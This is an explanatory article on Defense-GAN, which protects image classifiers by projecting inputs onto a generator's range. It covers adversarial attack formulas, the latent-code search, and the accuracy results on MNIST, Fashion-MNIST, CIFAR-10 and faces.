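# Defense-GAN: projecting images onto a generator's outputs before classification, and how the defense was broken

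## What are adversarial examples, and why would projecting an image onto a generator remove them?

Defense-GAN is a method for protecting image classifiers, the neural networks that assign images to categories, against images that someone has altered to cause a wrong answer. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) proposed it in *Defense-GAN*. The method leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a second network, a generator, trained on ordinary images of the same kind. For each input, a search finds the closest image that the generator can produce, and the classifier labels that image instead. The generated image was meant to keep the input's content without the alteration. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) broke the defense in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

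### Adversarial examples and the attacks that produce them

Very often, someone can change the pixels of a correctly classified image so slightly that a person would still give it the same label, but the classifier gives a wrong one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these altered inputs "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the example of a panda picture that looks the same to a person after it is altered, but that the network labels as some other animal.

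Random noise is much less effective than these computed changes. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues computed changes of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, that reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but about half were still classified correctly. Many of the computed examples also worked on other networks, including ones with a different architecture or different training data, a property known as transfer.

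The altered image is x′ = x + δ, where δ is the perturbation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines two common measures of the perturbation's size, using pixel values from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and it can stay small when many pixels change a little. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so a limit of 0.3 lets every pixel change by up to 0.3. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that neither is a perfect measure of what people notice. Athalye and colleagues divide the ℓ2 norm by the number of pixels to get the normalized distortion, which the main attack papers on Defense-GAN report.

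Three attacks matter for what follows. All of them use the gradient of a loss J(x, y), a number that is high when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. The gradient with respect to the pixels shows, for each pixel, which direction of change makes the loss rise. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

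x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

FGSM moves every pixel up or down by ε. This crude step works because the effects of many small changes add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, it shifts the output by εmn, which grows with n even though no pixel changes by more than ε. With ε = 0.25, FGSM caused a simple linear classifier to mislabel 99.9% of handwritten digits.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, repeats the FGSM step many times with a smaller step size. After each step it moves the image back inside the permitted distance from x. (The "projection" in its name is this moving back, and has nothing to do with generators.) The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) turns the problem round and looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds:

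minimize ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), with all pixels of x + δ between 0 and 1

Here f is a function that is at most zero exactly when the classifier outputs the attacker's chosen wrong label, and a binary search sets the constant c. On handwritten digits, when Carlini and Wagner could target whichever wrong label was easiest, the changes they needed had an average ℓ2 length of only 1.94.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier and the defense, including their weights, though Athalye and colleagues exclude the random numbers a defense draws at test time. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the labels, or train a substitute model and rely on its adversarial examples transferring to the target. Knowing the defense helps little if the attacker then uses a standard method against it. An adaptive attack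 is designed for the specific defense being tested. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that almost no defenses were tested with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They still circumvented all thirteen of the recent defenses they picked. Defense-GAN dates from the start of the 2017–2020 period.

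### Generators and latent codes

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator G turns a short vector of random numbers z, the latent code, into an image G(z). The discriminator D receives an image, real or generated, and outputs the probability that it is real. Training alternates between improving D at telling the two apart and improving G at producing images that D gets wrong:

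min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is an average over real images x in the first term and over latent codes z in the second. The codes are usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Ideally, training ends with the generated images having exactly the same distribution as the real ones.

In practice, training is often unstable, so Samangouei and colleagues used a variant, the Wasserstein GAN. It drops the logarithms and trains D to maximize E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))] while G tries to minimize it. D now outputs a score instead of a probability. If the score can't vary too steeply from one image to the next, the largest difference D can achieve between the two averages equals the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability must be moved, on average, to turn the distribution of generated images into that of real ones. This distance changes smoothly even when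 the generated images are poor, so G gets a useful training signal from the start.

The range of the generator is the set of all images G(z), and projecting an image means replacing it with the closest image in that set. The main Defense-GAN experiments used MNIST, which contains 70,000 grayscale images of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels, and Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format but shows clothing. Related work also used CelebA, which contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, and CIFAR-10, which contains small color images in ten classes.

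### Why the nearest generated image might be clean

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and nearly every setting of those pixels looks like static. Digits differ in far fewer ways, such as slant, stroke width and loop size. The manifold hypothesis is that natural images lie on or near a curved, low-dimensional surface (a manifold) in the space of all pixel settings. The outputs of a generator with a 20-number latent code form a surface of at most 20 dimensions, and if training has gone well, that surface lies close to the manifold of natural images.

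On this view, adversarial perturbations mostly point away from the surface. Ilyas, Jalal and colleagues (2017) reasoned in *The Robust Manifold Defense* that a classifier's output can be anything on images far from natural ones, because it was not trained on them, and that even small perturbations reach a very high-dimensional set of such images.

A rough calculation shows how much of a perturbation projection could remove. Suppose that near some digit the generator's range is a flat, 20-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional space of images. On average, a perturbation in a random direction has about 2.6% (20/784) of its squared length along the surface. Moving to the nearest point on the surface removes the rest, so a perturbation of length 2 shrinks to about 0.3. But attackers do not pick directions at random, and projection gives no protection against a perturbation chosen to run along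 the surface.

Some evidence supported the hypothesis. Song, Kim and colleagues (2018) found in *PixelDefend* that adversarial examples lie mainly in regions to which the training distribution gives low probability, whatever the attack and the target network. This is good support for the hypothesis where the attacks of the time are concerned, but those attacks limited only the size of the perturbation. They were not required to stay among plausible images, so the finding leaves open whether they could have. The linear account that Goodfellow and colleagues gave also supports the hypothesis. If the damage comes from many small changes adding up, an attacker confined to 20 directions has less to add, but still has something.

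### From compressed sensing to a defense

Gradient descent was already used to find latent codes in compressed sensing, the problem of recovering an unknown signal x* from measurements y = Ax* + η, where A is a known matrix, η is noise, and there are fewer measurements than unknowns. Infinitely many signals fit the data, so recovering x* requires an assumption about what signals look like. The usual assumption is sparsity, which means that most coefficients are zero in a suitable basis. Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, assumed instead that the signal lies near the range of a generator G. They ran gradient descent on the latent code z to minimize ‖AG(z) − y‖², from several random starting points, and kept the best result. With 25 measurements of an MNIST digit, they matched the standard sparse method's result with 400.

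They also proved a guarantee. For a random Gaussian A with enough measurements, and with high probability,

‖G(ẑ) − x*‖ ≤ 6 · min over z of ‖G(z) − x*‖ + 3‖η‖ + 2ϵ

where ẑ is the code found and ϵ is the amount by which the search falls short of the optimum. The error thus depends on how near the signal lies to the range, on the noise, and on the quality of the search.

If A is the identity matrix, the measurements are the image plus noise, and the method becomes projection. Let the noise be an adversarial perturbation δ, and let d be the distance from the clean image x to the generator's range. By the triangle inequality, the generated image closest to x + δ is at most d + ‖δ‖ from x + δ, and so at most d + 2‖δ‖ from x. This bound is weak because it allows the reconstruction to be further from x than the attacked image was. It also limits only distance, which is what matters in compressed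 sensing, whereas a defense needs the classifier to give the right label.

Two groups turned the method into a defense in late 2017. One was the Defense-GAN team at the University of Maryland, which also worked on compressed sensing. *Task-Aware Compressed Sensing with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kabkab, Samangouei and Chellappa, 2018) built on Bora and colleagues and trained the generator specifically for reconstruction. The other group was Ilyas and colleagues, two of whom, Ajil Jalal and Alexandros Dimakis, had worked on the original compressed-sensing paper. They called their version Invert-and-Classify (INC) and took the inversion step directly from that paper, treating the input as a noisy measurement of some true image in the generator's range. The main difference from Defense-GAN is that INC rejects an input if its reconstruction is too far from it. In their manuscript of December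 27, 2017, they describe Defense-GAN, already under anonymous review for ICLR 2018, as very similar and independent work.

Both groups had another reason to prefer gradient descent. An earlier defense, MagNet, also pulled inputs toward natural images, but it did so with a single pass through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. An attacker can differentiate through an autoencoder as easily as through the classifier. Gradient descent, with its hundreds or thousands of steps, looked much harder to differentiate through. Defense-GAN therefore had two possible sources of robustness, which a test can easily fail to distinguish. The projection might remove the perturbation, as the manifold hypothesis suggests, or the loop might only deprive the attacker of a gradient, which has nothing to do with that hypothesis.

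### Two assumptions

Projection works as intended only if clean images lie close to the generator's range, since otherwise it distorts them too. Kabkab and colleagues proved that the expected distance from a real image to the range goes to zero as GAN training proceeds. Their proof assumes that the networks have sufficient capacity and that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every update, conditions they say may be too strict in practice.

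Bora and colleagues projected complete test images onto a generator's range and found an average squared error of 0.005 per pixel on MNIST and 0.020 on CelebA, where the pixel scale is twice as wide. (Their MNIST generator was a variational autoencoder, another kind of generative model.) Over 784 pixels, an error of 0.005 amounts to an ℓ2 distance of about 2, which is as large as the average perturbation of 1.94 in the CW attack on the same kind of digits. Projection with such a generator moves a clean digit about as far as a strong attack does, so clean digits are not close to the range compared with the size of the perturbations. The defense could still work, because a slightly softened stroke adds to the distance but leaves the digit legible to a person and possibly to the classifier.

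The other assumption is that the range contains no adversarial images, such as a G(z) that is close to a real 3 and that a person would call a 3, but that the classifier labels as something else. If the range does contain one, an attacker can submit it as the input. A perfect projection returns it unchanged, because it is its own nearest generated image, and the classifier gets it wrong. Samangouei and colleagues hypothesized that adversarial noise follows a different distribution from the GAN's training images. But neither of the GAN training objectives above includes the classifier, so training G to produce realistic images doesn't discourage it from producing realistic images that a particular classifier mislabels.

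The two assumptions also conflict. If a generator could produce every possible image, it would satisfy the first assumption perfectly but remove no perturbations. A generator that could produce only ten images, one of each digit, would have no adversarial images in its range, but it would change most clean digits substantially and sometimes map them to the wrong digit. Any useful generator falls between these extremes, and experiments are needed to determine where. Ilyas and colleagues ran one such experiment before Defense-GAN appeared at its conference, and found pairs of nearly identical generated faces that their classifier labeled differently.

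## How does Defense-GAN search for the closest image the generator can make?

Defense-GAN searches numerically for the generated image closest to an input x, because no formula gives it. Samangouei and colleagues define the task as minimizing ‖G(z) − x‖², the sum of the squared pixel differences between the generated image G(z) and the input, over all latent codes z. The search starts from random latent codes and adjusts each one in small steps to bring its image closer to x.

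### The algorithm

1. Draw R latent codes at random.
2. From each code, take L steps of gradient descent on ‖G(z) − x‖².
3. Compare the R resulting images with x and keep the closest one, G(z*).
4. Give G(z*) to the classifier and output its label.

Each descent step has the form

z_{t+1} = z_t − η ∇_z ‖G(z_t) − x‖² = z_t − 2η J(z_t)ᵀ (G(z_t) − x)

η is the step size, and J(z) is the generator's Jacobian, the matrix of how much each pixel changes when each number in the code changes. The difference G(z_t) − x shows where the current image is too bright or too dark, and multiplying it by the transposed Jacobian turns those pixel errors into a direction in the space of codes. The search changes only z and keeps the generator's weights fixed. It doesn't use the classifier or the true label. It also doesn't have the clean image, so "closest" in step 3 means closest to the input as received, including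 any perturbation.

The minus sign makes the distance shrink. Appendix B of *Defense-GAN* prints a plus sign, which would move the generated image away from x. This must be a misprint, because the method minimizes the distance. The pseudocode by Ilyas and colleagues has a minus sign, as does that in *Precise Recovery of Latent Vectors from Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), which used the same descent to recover the codes that produced generated images.

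For their main tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Samangouei and colleagues set L = 200 and R = 10, which comes to 2,000 gradient computations per image. On CelebA faces they used only two starts.

### Local minima and restarts

G is a neural network with several nonlinear layers, so ‖G(z) − x‖² is not a convex function of z. Its surface has many valleys of different depths, and the starting point affects which one descent reaches. Suppose the input is a 4 and the starting code produces a 7. Descent may change the 7 into something like a 9 and then stop, because every small change to the code now makes the match worse. The classifier would then receive a 9, even though a good 4 exists elsewhere in the latent space.

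Heckel, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Rate-Optimal Denoising with Deep Neural Networks*, plotted such a surface for a small generator with random weights and a latent code of two numbers. The lowest point was at the correct code, but plain descent could get stuck in a nearly flat region around the negative of that code. To avoid this, they checked before each step whether −z gave a smaller error than z, and switched to −z if it did. They proved that this method gets close to the correct code from any nonzero start if the weights are random, each layer is sufficiently wider than the one before, and the noise is small enough. A trained generator's weights are not random, so the proof does not cover Defense-GAN.

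The problem is computationally hard in the worst case. In *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019) studied generators built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. They proved that for networks with four such layers, it is NP-complete to decide whether any code produces a given output exactly. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in time that grows polynomially with its size. However, the proof uses specially constructed networks. They also showed that generators with random weights and sufficiently widening layers are easy to invert when the generator can produce the image exactly. Trained generators are not guaranteed to be either hard or easy to invert.

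Defense-GAN relies on restarts instead. If each descent independently has probability p of ending in a good valley, the probability that at least one of R descents does is 1 − (1 − p)^R. With p = 0.3, ten starts raise the chance from 30% to 97%. The selection rule then finds the best of the ten without using the label, because a poor valley usually leaves a larger distance to x. The selection can still be wrong when the perturbation has moved the input closer to a generated image of another class. R had a very large effect on accuracy, which the next section covers.

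### Running time

The L steps of one descent must run in sequence, because each begins where the previous one ended, but the restarts are independent and can run in parallel. The times that Samangouei and colleagues measured on one graphics card (an NVIDIA GeForce GTX Titan X) reflect this difference. With ten starts, a reconstruction took an average of 0.17 seconds at L = 50, 0.34 at L = 100 and 0.68 at L = 200. At L = 200, increasing the number of starts from one to twenty raised the time only from 0.54 to 0.83 seconds.

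Samangouei and colleagues considered these times acceptable for most applications, but they are long for classifying a 28 × 28 image, and larger generators take longer. Lei and colleagues reported that inverting one MNIST image by gradient descent takes several minutes on average, much longer than the times measured for Defense-GAN. The difference is probably because Defense-GAN stops after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the search has converged. *Invert and Defend* (2019) also describes the search as extremely slow and notes that the learning rate and number of steps need careful tuning for each dataset. It instead trains a second network to estimate the code directly, then starts the descent from that estimate.

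### Training the classifier on originals or reconstructions

The classifier labels only generated images, but Samangouei and colleagues allow it to be trained on the original images (Defense-GAN-Orig), on their reconstructions (Defense-GAN-Rec), or on a mixture. Training on originals means that an existing classifier needs no changes, which was one of the method's selling points. Training on reconstructions exposes the classifier to the blurred strokes and other errors that the projection introduces.

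They argued that the choice should not matter in theory, since a good enough GAN reproduces clean images almost exactly. In practice, training on reconstructions requires running the search on every training image. At 0.68 seconds each, the 50,000 MNIST training images would take more than nine hours if processed one after another. Samangouei and colleagues warn in their code's documentation that training on reconstructions computed during training is slow when L is large.

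### How Invert-and-Classify differs

INC, the defense by Ilyas and colleagues, runs a rejection test between the search and the classifier. If the distance ‖G(z*) − x‖ reaches a threshold τ, INC rejects the input as unnatural. Samangouei and colleagues also proposed thresholding this distance, but to detect attacks, separately from the Defense-GAN defense.

A good threshold τ may be hard to find. With the MNIST generator that Bora and colleagues used, clean digits were typically about 2 from their reconstructions in ℓ2 distance, so τ would have to be well above 2 to avoid rejecting many of them. A perturbation of length 2 at right angles to the reconstruction error would raise the distance only to about 2.8. Any image exactly in the generator's range passes the test if the search finds its code, however the classifier labels it.

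INC typically ran more than 2,000 steps, and its pseudocode has only one random start and omits the rejection test. Defense-GAN divided about the same number of gradient computations among ten short descents. INC used the Adam optimizer, which adapts the step size for each number in the latent code, with an initial learning rate of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.01 on CelebA. Its latent codes had 20 numbers for digits and 128 for faces.

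### The theoretical motivation

Samangouei and colleagues supported the projection with two results about ideal GAN training. According to their Lemma 1, a generator is optimal for the Wasserstein objective if and only if generated and real images have the same probability density, except possibly on a set of zero volume. Their proof sketch uses a discriminator that outputs 1 wherever real images are at least as probable as generated ones and 0 elsewhere. The jump between 0 and 1 violates the Wasserstein GAN's limit on how steeply the discriminator's output can change. The lemma still holds, because the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is zero only when they are identical.

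The second result is the theorem by Kabkab and colleagues on the shrinking distance from real images to the range:

E[min over z of ‖G_t(z) − x‖] → 0 as t → ∞

where G_t is the generator after t training steps. Besides sufficient capacity and an optimal discriminator at every update, the theorem assumes that each update of the generator improves the training objective, and that real images come from a continuous distribution on a bounded region. The proof starts from an earlier result that, under these conditions, the density of generated images converges to that of real images. Wherever the generated density is positive, some code produces the image exactly, so the distance is zero. As training proceeds, the places where the generated density is still zero are, apart from a set of very small volume, places where real images are very rare. Since pixel values are bounded, those places contribute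 little to the average.

This proof does not apply to a generator with a 128-number code. The generator's outputs form a surface of at most 128 dimensions, which has zero volume in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images, so the outputs have no probability density in that space. If they filled a positive volume, as the proof requires, they would also include many slightly perturbed versions of real images, so the theorem's conditions conflict with the purpose of the defense.

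Even without this problem, the two results would only show that an ideal projection preserves clean images. They concern the minimum over all codes, which a search with 200 steps may not reach, and they don't cover what happens to a perturbation. A linear generator is simple enough that we can calculate both how close the search gets to the minimum and what happens to a perturbation.

### What projection removes when the generator is linear

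Let G(z) = Wz, where W is a matrix with n = 784 rows, one per pixel, and k = 128 columns. Suppose first that the columns are orthonormal, meaning they have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The squared distance ‖Wz − x‖² is then a convex function of z with a single minimum at z* = Wᵀx, so restarts are unnecessary. The reconstruction is WWᵀx.

If the clean image x lies in the range and the input is x + δ, the reconstruction is

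WWᵀ(x + δ) = x + WWᵀδ

The projection returns the clean image unchanged, plus the part of the perturbation that lies along the range. For random noise with the same variance σ² in every pixel, the expected squared length is nσ² before projection and kσ² after it. The projection therefore keeps k/n = 128/784, or about 16%, of the squared length, which is about 40% of the length. Random noise of length 2 shrinks to about 0.8, compared with 0.3 for the 20-number code in the earlier calculation.

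The ratio k/n also describes some nonlinear generators. Heckel and colleagues proved that for generators with random weights, their descent method reduces the squared length of random noise to the order of k/n, up to factors that depend on the network. They then trained two generators on MNIST, with codes of 10 and 20 numbers, and found that the errors also grew in proportion to the noise. The generator with the shorter code removed noise about twice as well but reproduced clean digits less accurately. These results are for Gaussian noise, whose direction does not depend on the classifier, so they give no guarantee against an attacker.

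### Why stopping early acts as a filter

The columns of W were orthonormal in that example, so descent approached the minimum at the same rate in every direction. With most generators, some changes to the code change the image much more than others. For a linear generator, the singular values of W measure this. Each singular value s corresponds to a pair of directions, one in code space and one in image space, and moving the code by 1 along the first moves the image by s along the second. If the codes come from a standard Gaussian, s² is the variance of the generated images along the image direction. Large singular values therefore correspond to the ways generated images differ most, and small ones to rarer details.

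Let b be the component of the input x along one of these image directions, and a the same component of the current reconstruction. One descent step changes a to

a − 2ηs²(a − b)

so the gap between a and b shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ηs² at every step. If the search starts from z = 0, then after L steps it has recovered the fraction

1 − (1 − 2ηs²)^L

of the input's component. With η = 0.1, the fractions are:

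| s² | L = 25 | L = 200 | L = 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 33% | 96% |
| 0.001 | 0.5% | 4% | 27% |

After 25 steps the reconstruction contains the strong directions and almost nothing else. The weak directions come in later, and the search reconstructs a perturbation the same way as genuine content. Suppose that 64 of the 128 directions have s² = 1 and the other 64 have s² = 0.01. About 9% of the squared length of random noise then remains at L = 200, and nearly 16% at L = 1600, which is almost as much as after a complete projection. But at L = 200 the reconstruction also lacks two-thirds of the clean image's content in the weak directions. Stopping early filters out noise and fine detail together, and an attacker can avoid this filtering by putting the perturbation in the strong directions.

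This filter was known long before Defense-GAN. Gradient descent on a linear least-squares problem is also called Landweber iteration. *EarlyStopping* (2025), which presents software for such iterative methods, gives the same formula with ω in place of 2η. *On the filtering effect of iterative regularization algorithms for linear least-squares problems* (2013) compared six rules for choosing the step size on a standard test problem. With all six, the recovered fractions rose from 0 toward 1, fastest for the largest singular values.

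Defense-GAN starts its search from random codes instead of zero, so two runs on the same image can return slightly different images, even where there are no local minima. In the linear model, whatever the search has not yet recovered from the input is left over from the starting code. With s² = 0.01 and L = 200, 67% of the random starting component is still in the reconstruction.

A real generator is nonlinear, so its Jacobian changes with z. A direction that is weak at one code may be strong at another, and a poor start can leave the search in a bad local minimum no matter how many steps it takes. The table therefore can't predict the best L for a GAN. But some nonlinear generators behave similarly. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) found that when gradient descent adjusts the weights of an untrained convolutional generator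 to match a noisy picture, the generator fits the underlying picture faster than the noise.

Ilyas and colleagues ran into this effect in a version of INC for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They had no good pretrained generator for it, so they fixed the latent code and adjusted the weights of an untrained network for each input. Against perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1, they had to stop after 100 steps, because with more steps the network also reproduced the perturbation and the image remained adversarial. Stopping that early also lowered accuracy on clean photographs. Adjusting weights lets a network produce a far wider range of images than adjusting a short code does, so a GAN's range may limit how much of the perturbation it reproduces, even after many steps. Samangouei and colleagues still found that Defense-GAN's accuracy on attacked digits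 began to fall beyond a certain L, which they also attributed to a long search retaining some of the adversarial noise.

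## How much accuracy on clean images did the projection cost, and how did that depend on the generator?

On handwritten digits, projection barely reduced accuracy on clean images, as long as the search had enough restarts and steps. On the small color photographs of CIFAR-10, it cut a classifier's accuracy from 95% to 44%. Such losses also limit accuracy under attack, because an attacker can submit an image unchanged.

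Projection can lead to a wrong label for a clean image x in three ways:

- Range error: the generator cannot produce any image close to x.
- Search error: the generator can produce a close image, but gradient descent does not find its code.
- Labeling error: a person would still label the reconstruction correctly, but the classifier does not.

Range error and search error add up to the distance between x and its reconstruction:

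‖G(z*) − x‖ = min over z of ‖G(z) − x‖ + [‖G(z*) − x‖ − min over z of ‖G(z) − x‖]

Range error is the distance between an image and the closest image the generator can produce. Search error is the extra distance that remains when the search doesn't find that closest image. Labeling error depends on the classifier and isn't part of the distance. A better generator reduces range error, more restarts reduce search error, and training the classifier on reconstructions reduces labeling error. An experiment that changes only one of these can therefore show which error lowered the accuracy.

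### Restarts

Samangouei and colleagues varied the number of restarts R while keeping L at 100 steps. They trained a small convolutional classifier, Model F, on either reconstructions (Rec) or original images (Orig). For the attacked digits in the table, they ran FGSM with ε = 0.3 on a stand-in network.

| R | MNIST clean, Rec | MNIST clean, Orig | MNIST attacked, Rec | Fashion-MNIST clean, Rec | Fashion-MNIST clean, Orig |
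|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.704 | 0.644 | 0.533 | 0.843 | 0.560 |
| 2 | 0.862 | 0.808 | 0.672 | 0.899 | 0.779 |
| 5 | 0.952 | 0.921 | 0.820 | 0.926 | 0.673 |
| 10 | 0.981 | 0.956 | 0.896 | 0.910 | 0.819 |
| 20 | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.946 | – | – |

Even after retraining, the defense mislabeled about three in ten clean digits with one start, but only about three in a thousand with twenty. The Orig column is the clearest evidence that search error caused the difference. Neither its classifier nor the generator depends on R, the number of starts, so accuracy rose from 0.644 to 0.975 only because search error fell.

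Restarts helped less than they would have if the starts were independent. With a 64% chance of the right label per start, two independent starts would give 87% accuracy and five would give 99%, but the measured accuracies were 81% and 92%. Some digits were probably harder to find than others, and the closest of several reconstructions may sometimes have shown the wrong digit.

Accuracy on attacked digits also rose with R and had not begun to fall at R = 20. Within this range, the only drawback of extra restarts is more computation.

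### Steps, and why L is hard to tune

The number of steps L involves a real trade-off. These are the results with ten restarts and the classifier trained on reconstructions:

| L | MNIST clean | MNIST attacked | Fashion-MNIST clean | Fashion-MNIST attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.927 | 0.796 | 0.804 | 0.404 |
| 50 | 0.957 | 0.852 | 0.868 | 0.441 |
| 100 | 0.973 | 0.895 | 0.910 | 0.481 |
| 200 | 0.986 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.512 |
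| 400 | 0.987 | 0.933 | 0.949 | 0.513 |
| 800 | 0.993 | 0.932 | 0.959 | 0.552 |
| 1600 | 0.996 | 0.908 | 0.964 | 0.534 |

Small differences in accuracy mean little, because the same setting, L = 100 and R = 10, gave a clean MNIST accuracy of 0.973 in one experiment and 0.981 in the other. But the fall on attacked digits from 0.933 to 0.908 is several times larger than the spread that Samangouei and colleagues report for those two figures. On Fashion-MNIST, the corresponding fall from 0.552 to 0.534 is within the spread.

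Moving the reconstruction closer to a clean input always moves it closer to the right answer, but on an attacked image a longer search also recovers more of the perturbation, as in the linear example. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) describes the same problem in another reconstruction-based defense, where minimizing the ordinary reconstruction error on an attacked image restores the perturbation.

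The best L therefore depends on the size of the perturbation, which the defender does not know. At L = 400, an FGSM attack with ε = 0.1 left MNIST accuracy at 0.986, about the same as on clean digits. Missing detail was still the main problem, and a longer search would probably have helped. With ε = 0.3, accuracy had already stopped rising. The defender can't choose L using clean validation images, because the longest search always gives the best accuracy on them, and tuning on simulated attacks fits L to those attacks. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that L and R may be hard to tune without knowing the attack.

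### An odd result on Fashion-MNIST

On clean Fashion-MNIST images, the classifier trained on reconstructions (Rec) was 4 to 28 percentage points more accurate than the one trained on original images (Orig). Samangouei and colleagues describe the two as comparable across values of L and R, which is roughly right for MNIST. With one restart on Fashion-MNIST, training on reconstructions raised accuracy from 0.56 to 0.84 without any change to the search or the generator. Much of the loss therefore came from the classifier mislabeling reconstructions. The Orig classifier's accuracy was 0.78 with two restarts, 0.67 with five and 0.82 with ten. Search error doesn't explain the dip at five, because more restarts should find closer images.

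The clean accuracy of 0.964 at L = 1600 is stranger. The best undefended Fashion-MNIST classifier in the same paper reached only 0.935, so the figure would mean that projected images were easier to classify than the original photographs. The paper doesn't explain this or give Model F's accuracy without the defense. Model F is the paper's classifier B without its dropout layers, which randomly switch off parts of a network during training, and B scored only 0.747.

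An improvement is possible. The projection uses only the image and some random starting codes, so it can't add information about the class, but it can discard variation that confuses a particular classifier. However, *Invert and Defend*, a later paper that Samangouei and Chellappa co-wrote, reports that Defense-GAN lowered clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 0.92 to 0.81. The generator and classifier were different, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. But a loss of about ten points is easier to believe than a gain, and the 0.964 should not count as evidence that projection preserves clean accuracy. On MNIST, the later test found a fall from 0.99 to 0.98, in line with the original results.

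### Why a small pixel error need not preserve the class

CIFAR-10 images show animals and vehicles in varied poses and against varied backgrounds. *Invert and Defend* compared several ways of finding latent codes for the CIFAR-10 test images, and measured the mean squared pixel error of the reconstructions and a pretrained classifier's accuracy on them. ALI and AGE are earlier methods that train a generator and an encoder together.

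| Method | Pixel error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ALI | 0.32 | 35% |
| AGE | 0.06 | 43% |
| Direct gradient descent, 200 steps | 0.03 | 44% |
| Learned encoder | 0.10 | 59% |
| Learned encoder, then 200 steps | 0.08 | 59% |

Direct descent, the method Defense-GAN uses, had by far the lowest pixel error. The classifier was 15 percentage points more accurate on reconstructions from an encoder trained partly to keep them realistic, even though their pixel error was more than three times as large. Running 200 descent steps from the encoder's estimate lowered the pixel error but did not change the accuracy.

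Squared error weights every pixel equally, but the evidence for a class may be in a small part of the image. Suppose a cat's face fills 8 × 8 pixels of a 32 × 32 photograph, or one sixteenth of it. A reconstruction that is off by 0.5 at every pixel of the face and perfect elsewhere has a mean squared error of about 0.016. A reconstruction that preserves the face's details but is 0.2 too bright everywhere has an error of 0.04, so gradient descent on squared error favors the first reconstruction even though its face is badly wrong.

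Squared error also favors blur. If a patch of fur has pixel variance v, a smooth patch of the right average color has an error of v. A patch of equally sharp fur whose hairs fall in unrelated places has an error of 2v, although it looks much more like a cat.

Even digits have this problem to some degree. Five white pixels, an ℓ2 distance of about 2.2, might be enough to close the top of an open 4 and turn it into something like a 9. Projecting a clean digit onto the generator of Bora and colleagues typically moved it about that far.

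A search over latent codes can also find an image that matches the input's pixels but doesn't look natural, because plain gradient descent can move the code z to places where the generator rarely or never had to produce a good image during training. The measurements in *Invert and Defend* fit this explanation. Images found by plain gradient descent had a Fréchet inception distance of 40, compared with 22 for the encoder's images. This distance compares image features with those of real photographs, and a lower score means more realistic images.

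The CIFAR-10 result shows that more restarts won't necessarily improve accuracy. Direct descent found closer images than the encoder did, so it had less search error as defined above. A more thorough search might find an image that is closer still and also shows the right class, but the objective doesn't ensure this.

### Faces and photographs with stronger generators

Clean accuracy varies widely with the images and the generator. In *Ensembling with Deep Generative Views*, Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2021) measured it with StyleGAN2, a much stronger generator than those available to the Defense-GAN team. To project each image, they minimized a combination of pixel error and perceptual distance, which compares images by the features a trained network extracts from them. The table compares their results with earlier ones.

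| Images | Projection | Source | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Defense-GAN | *Invert and Defend* | 99% | 98% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Defense-GAN | *Invert and Defend* | 92% | 81% |
| CelebA | Defense-GAN | *Invert and Defend* | 97% | 89% |
| CelebA, gender | INC | Ilyas and colleagues | 97% | 84% |
| CelebA-HQ, smiling or not | StyleGAN2 | Chai and colleagues | 93.6% | 93.4% |
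| CIFAR-10 | Defense-GAN | *Invert and Defend* | 95% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | StyleGAN2 | Chai and colleagues | 95.0% | 84.7% |
| ImageNet | Untrained network | Ilyas and colleagues | 71% | 35–52% |

With INC, the error rate on gender classification rose from 3% to 16%, a large increase for a task with only two possible answers.

With StyleGAN2, projection caused almost no loss of accuracy in classifying smiles. Accuracy was 92.2% with only an encoder's starting estimate, before any gradient descent, and it stopped improving after about 250 steps, although the reconstructions kept getting closer to the originals. The conditions were favorable because the portraits were large and aligned, and smiles are easy to see. StyleGAN2 was worst at reconstructing portraits that contained text, large headwear or objects other than faces, which looks like range error. For cars, Chai and colleagues had to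 replace 196 detailed classes with three body types because the reconstructions did not preserve the make and model.

They also found that ordinary Gaussian noise could disrupt the search. The noise alone hardly affected their face classifiers, but the projection failed to find good reconstructions of the noisy faces, so accuracy was lower with the projection than without it.

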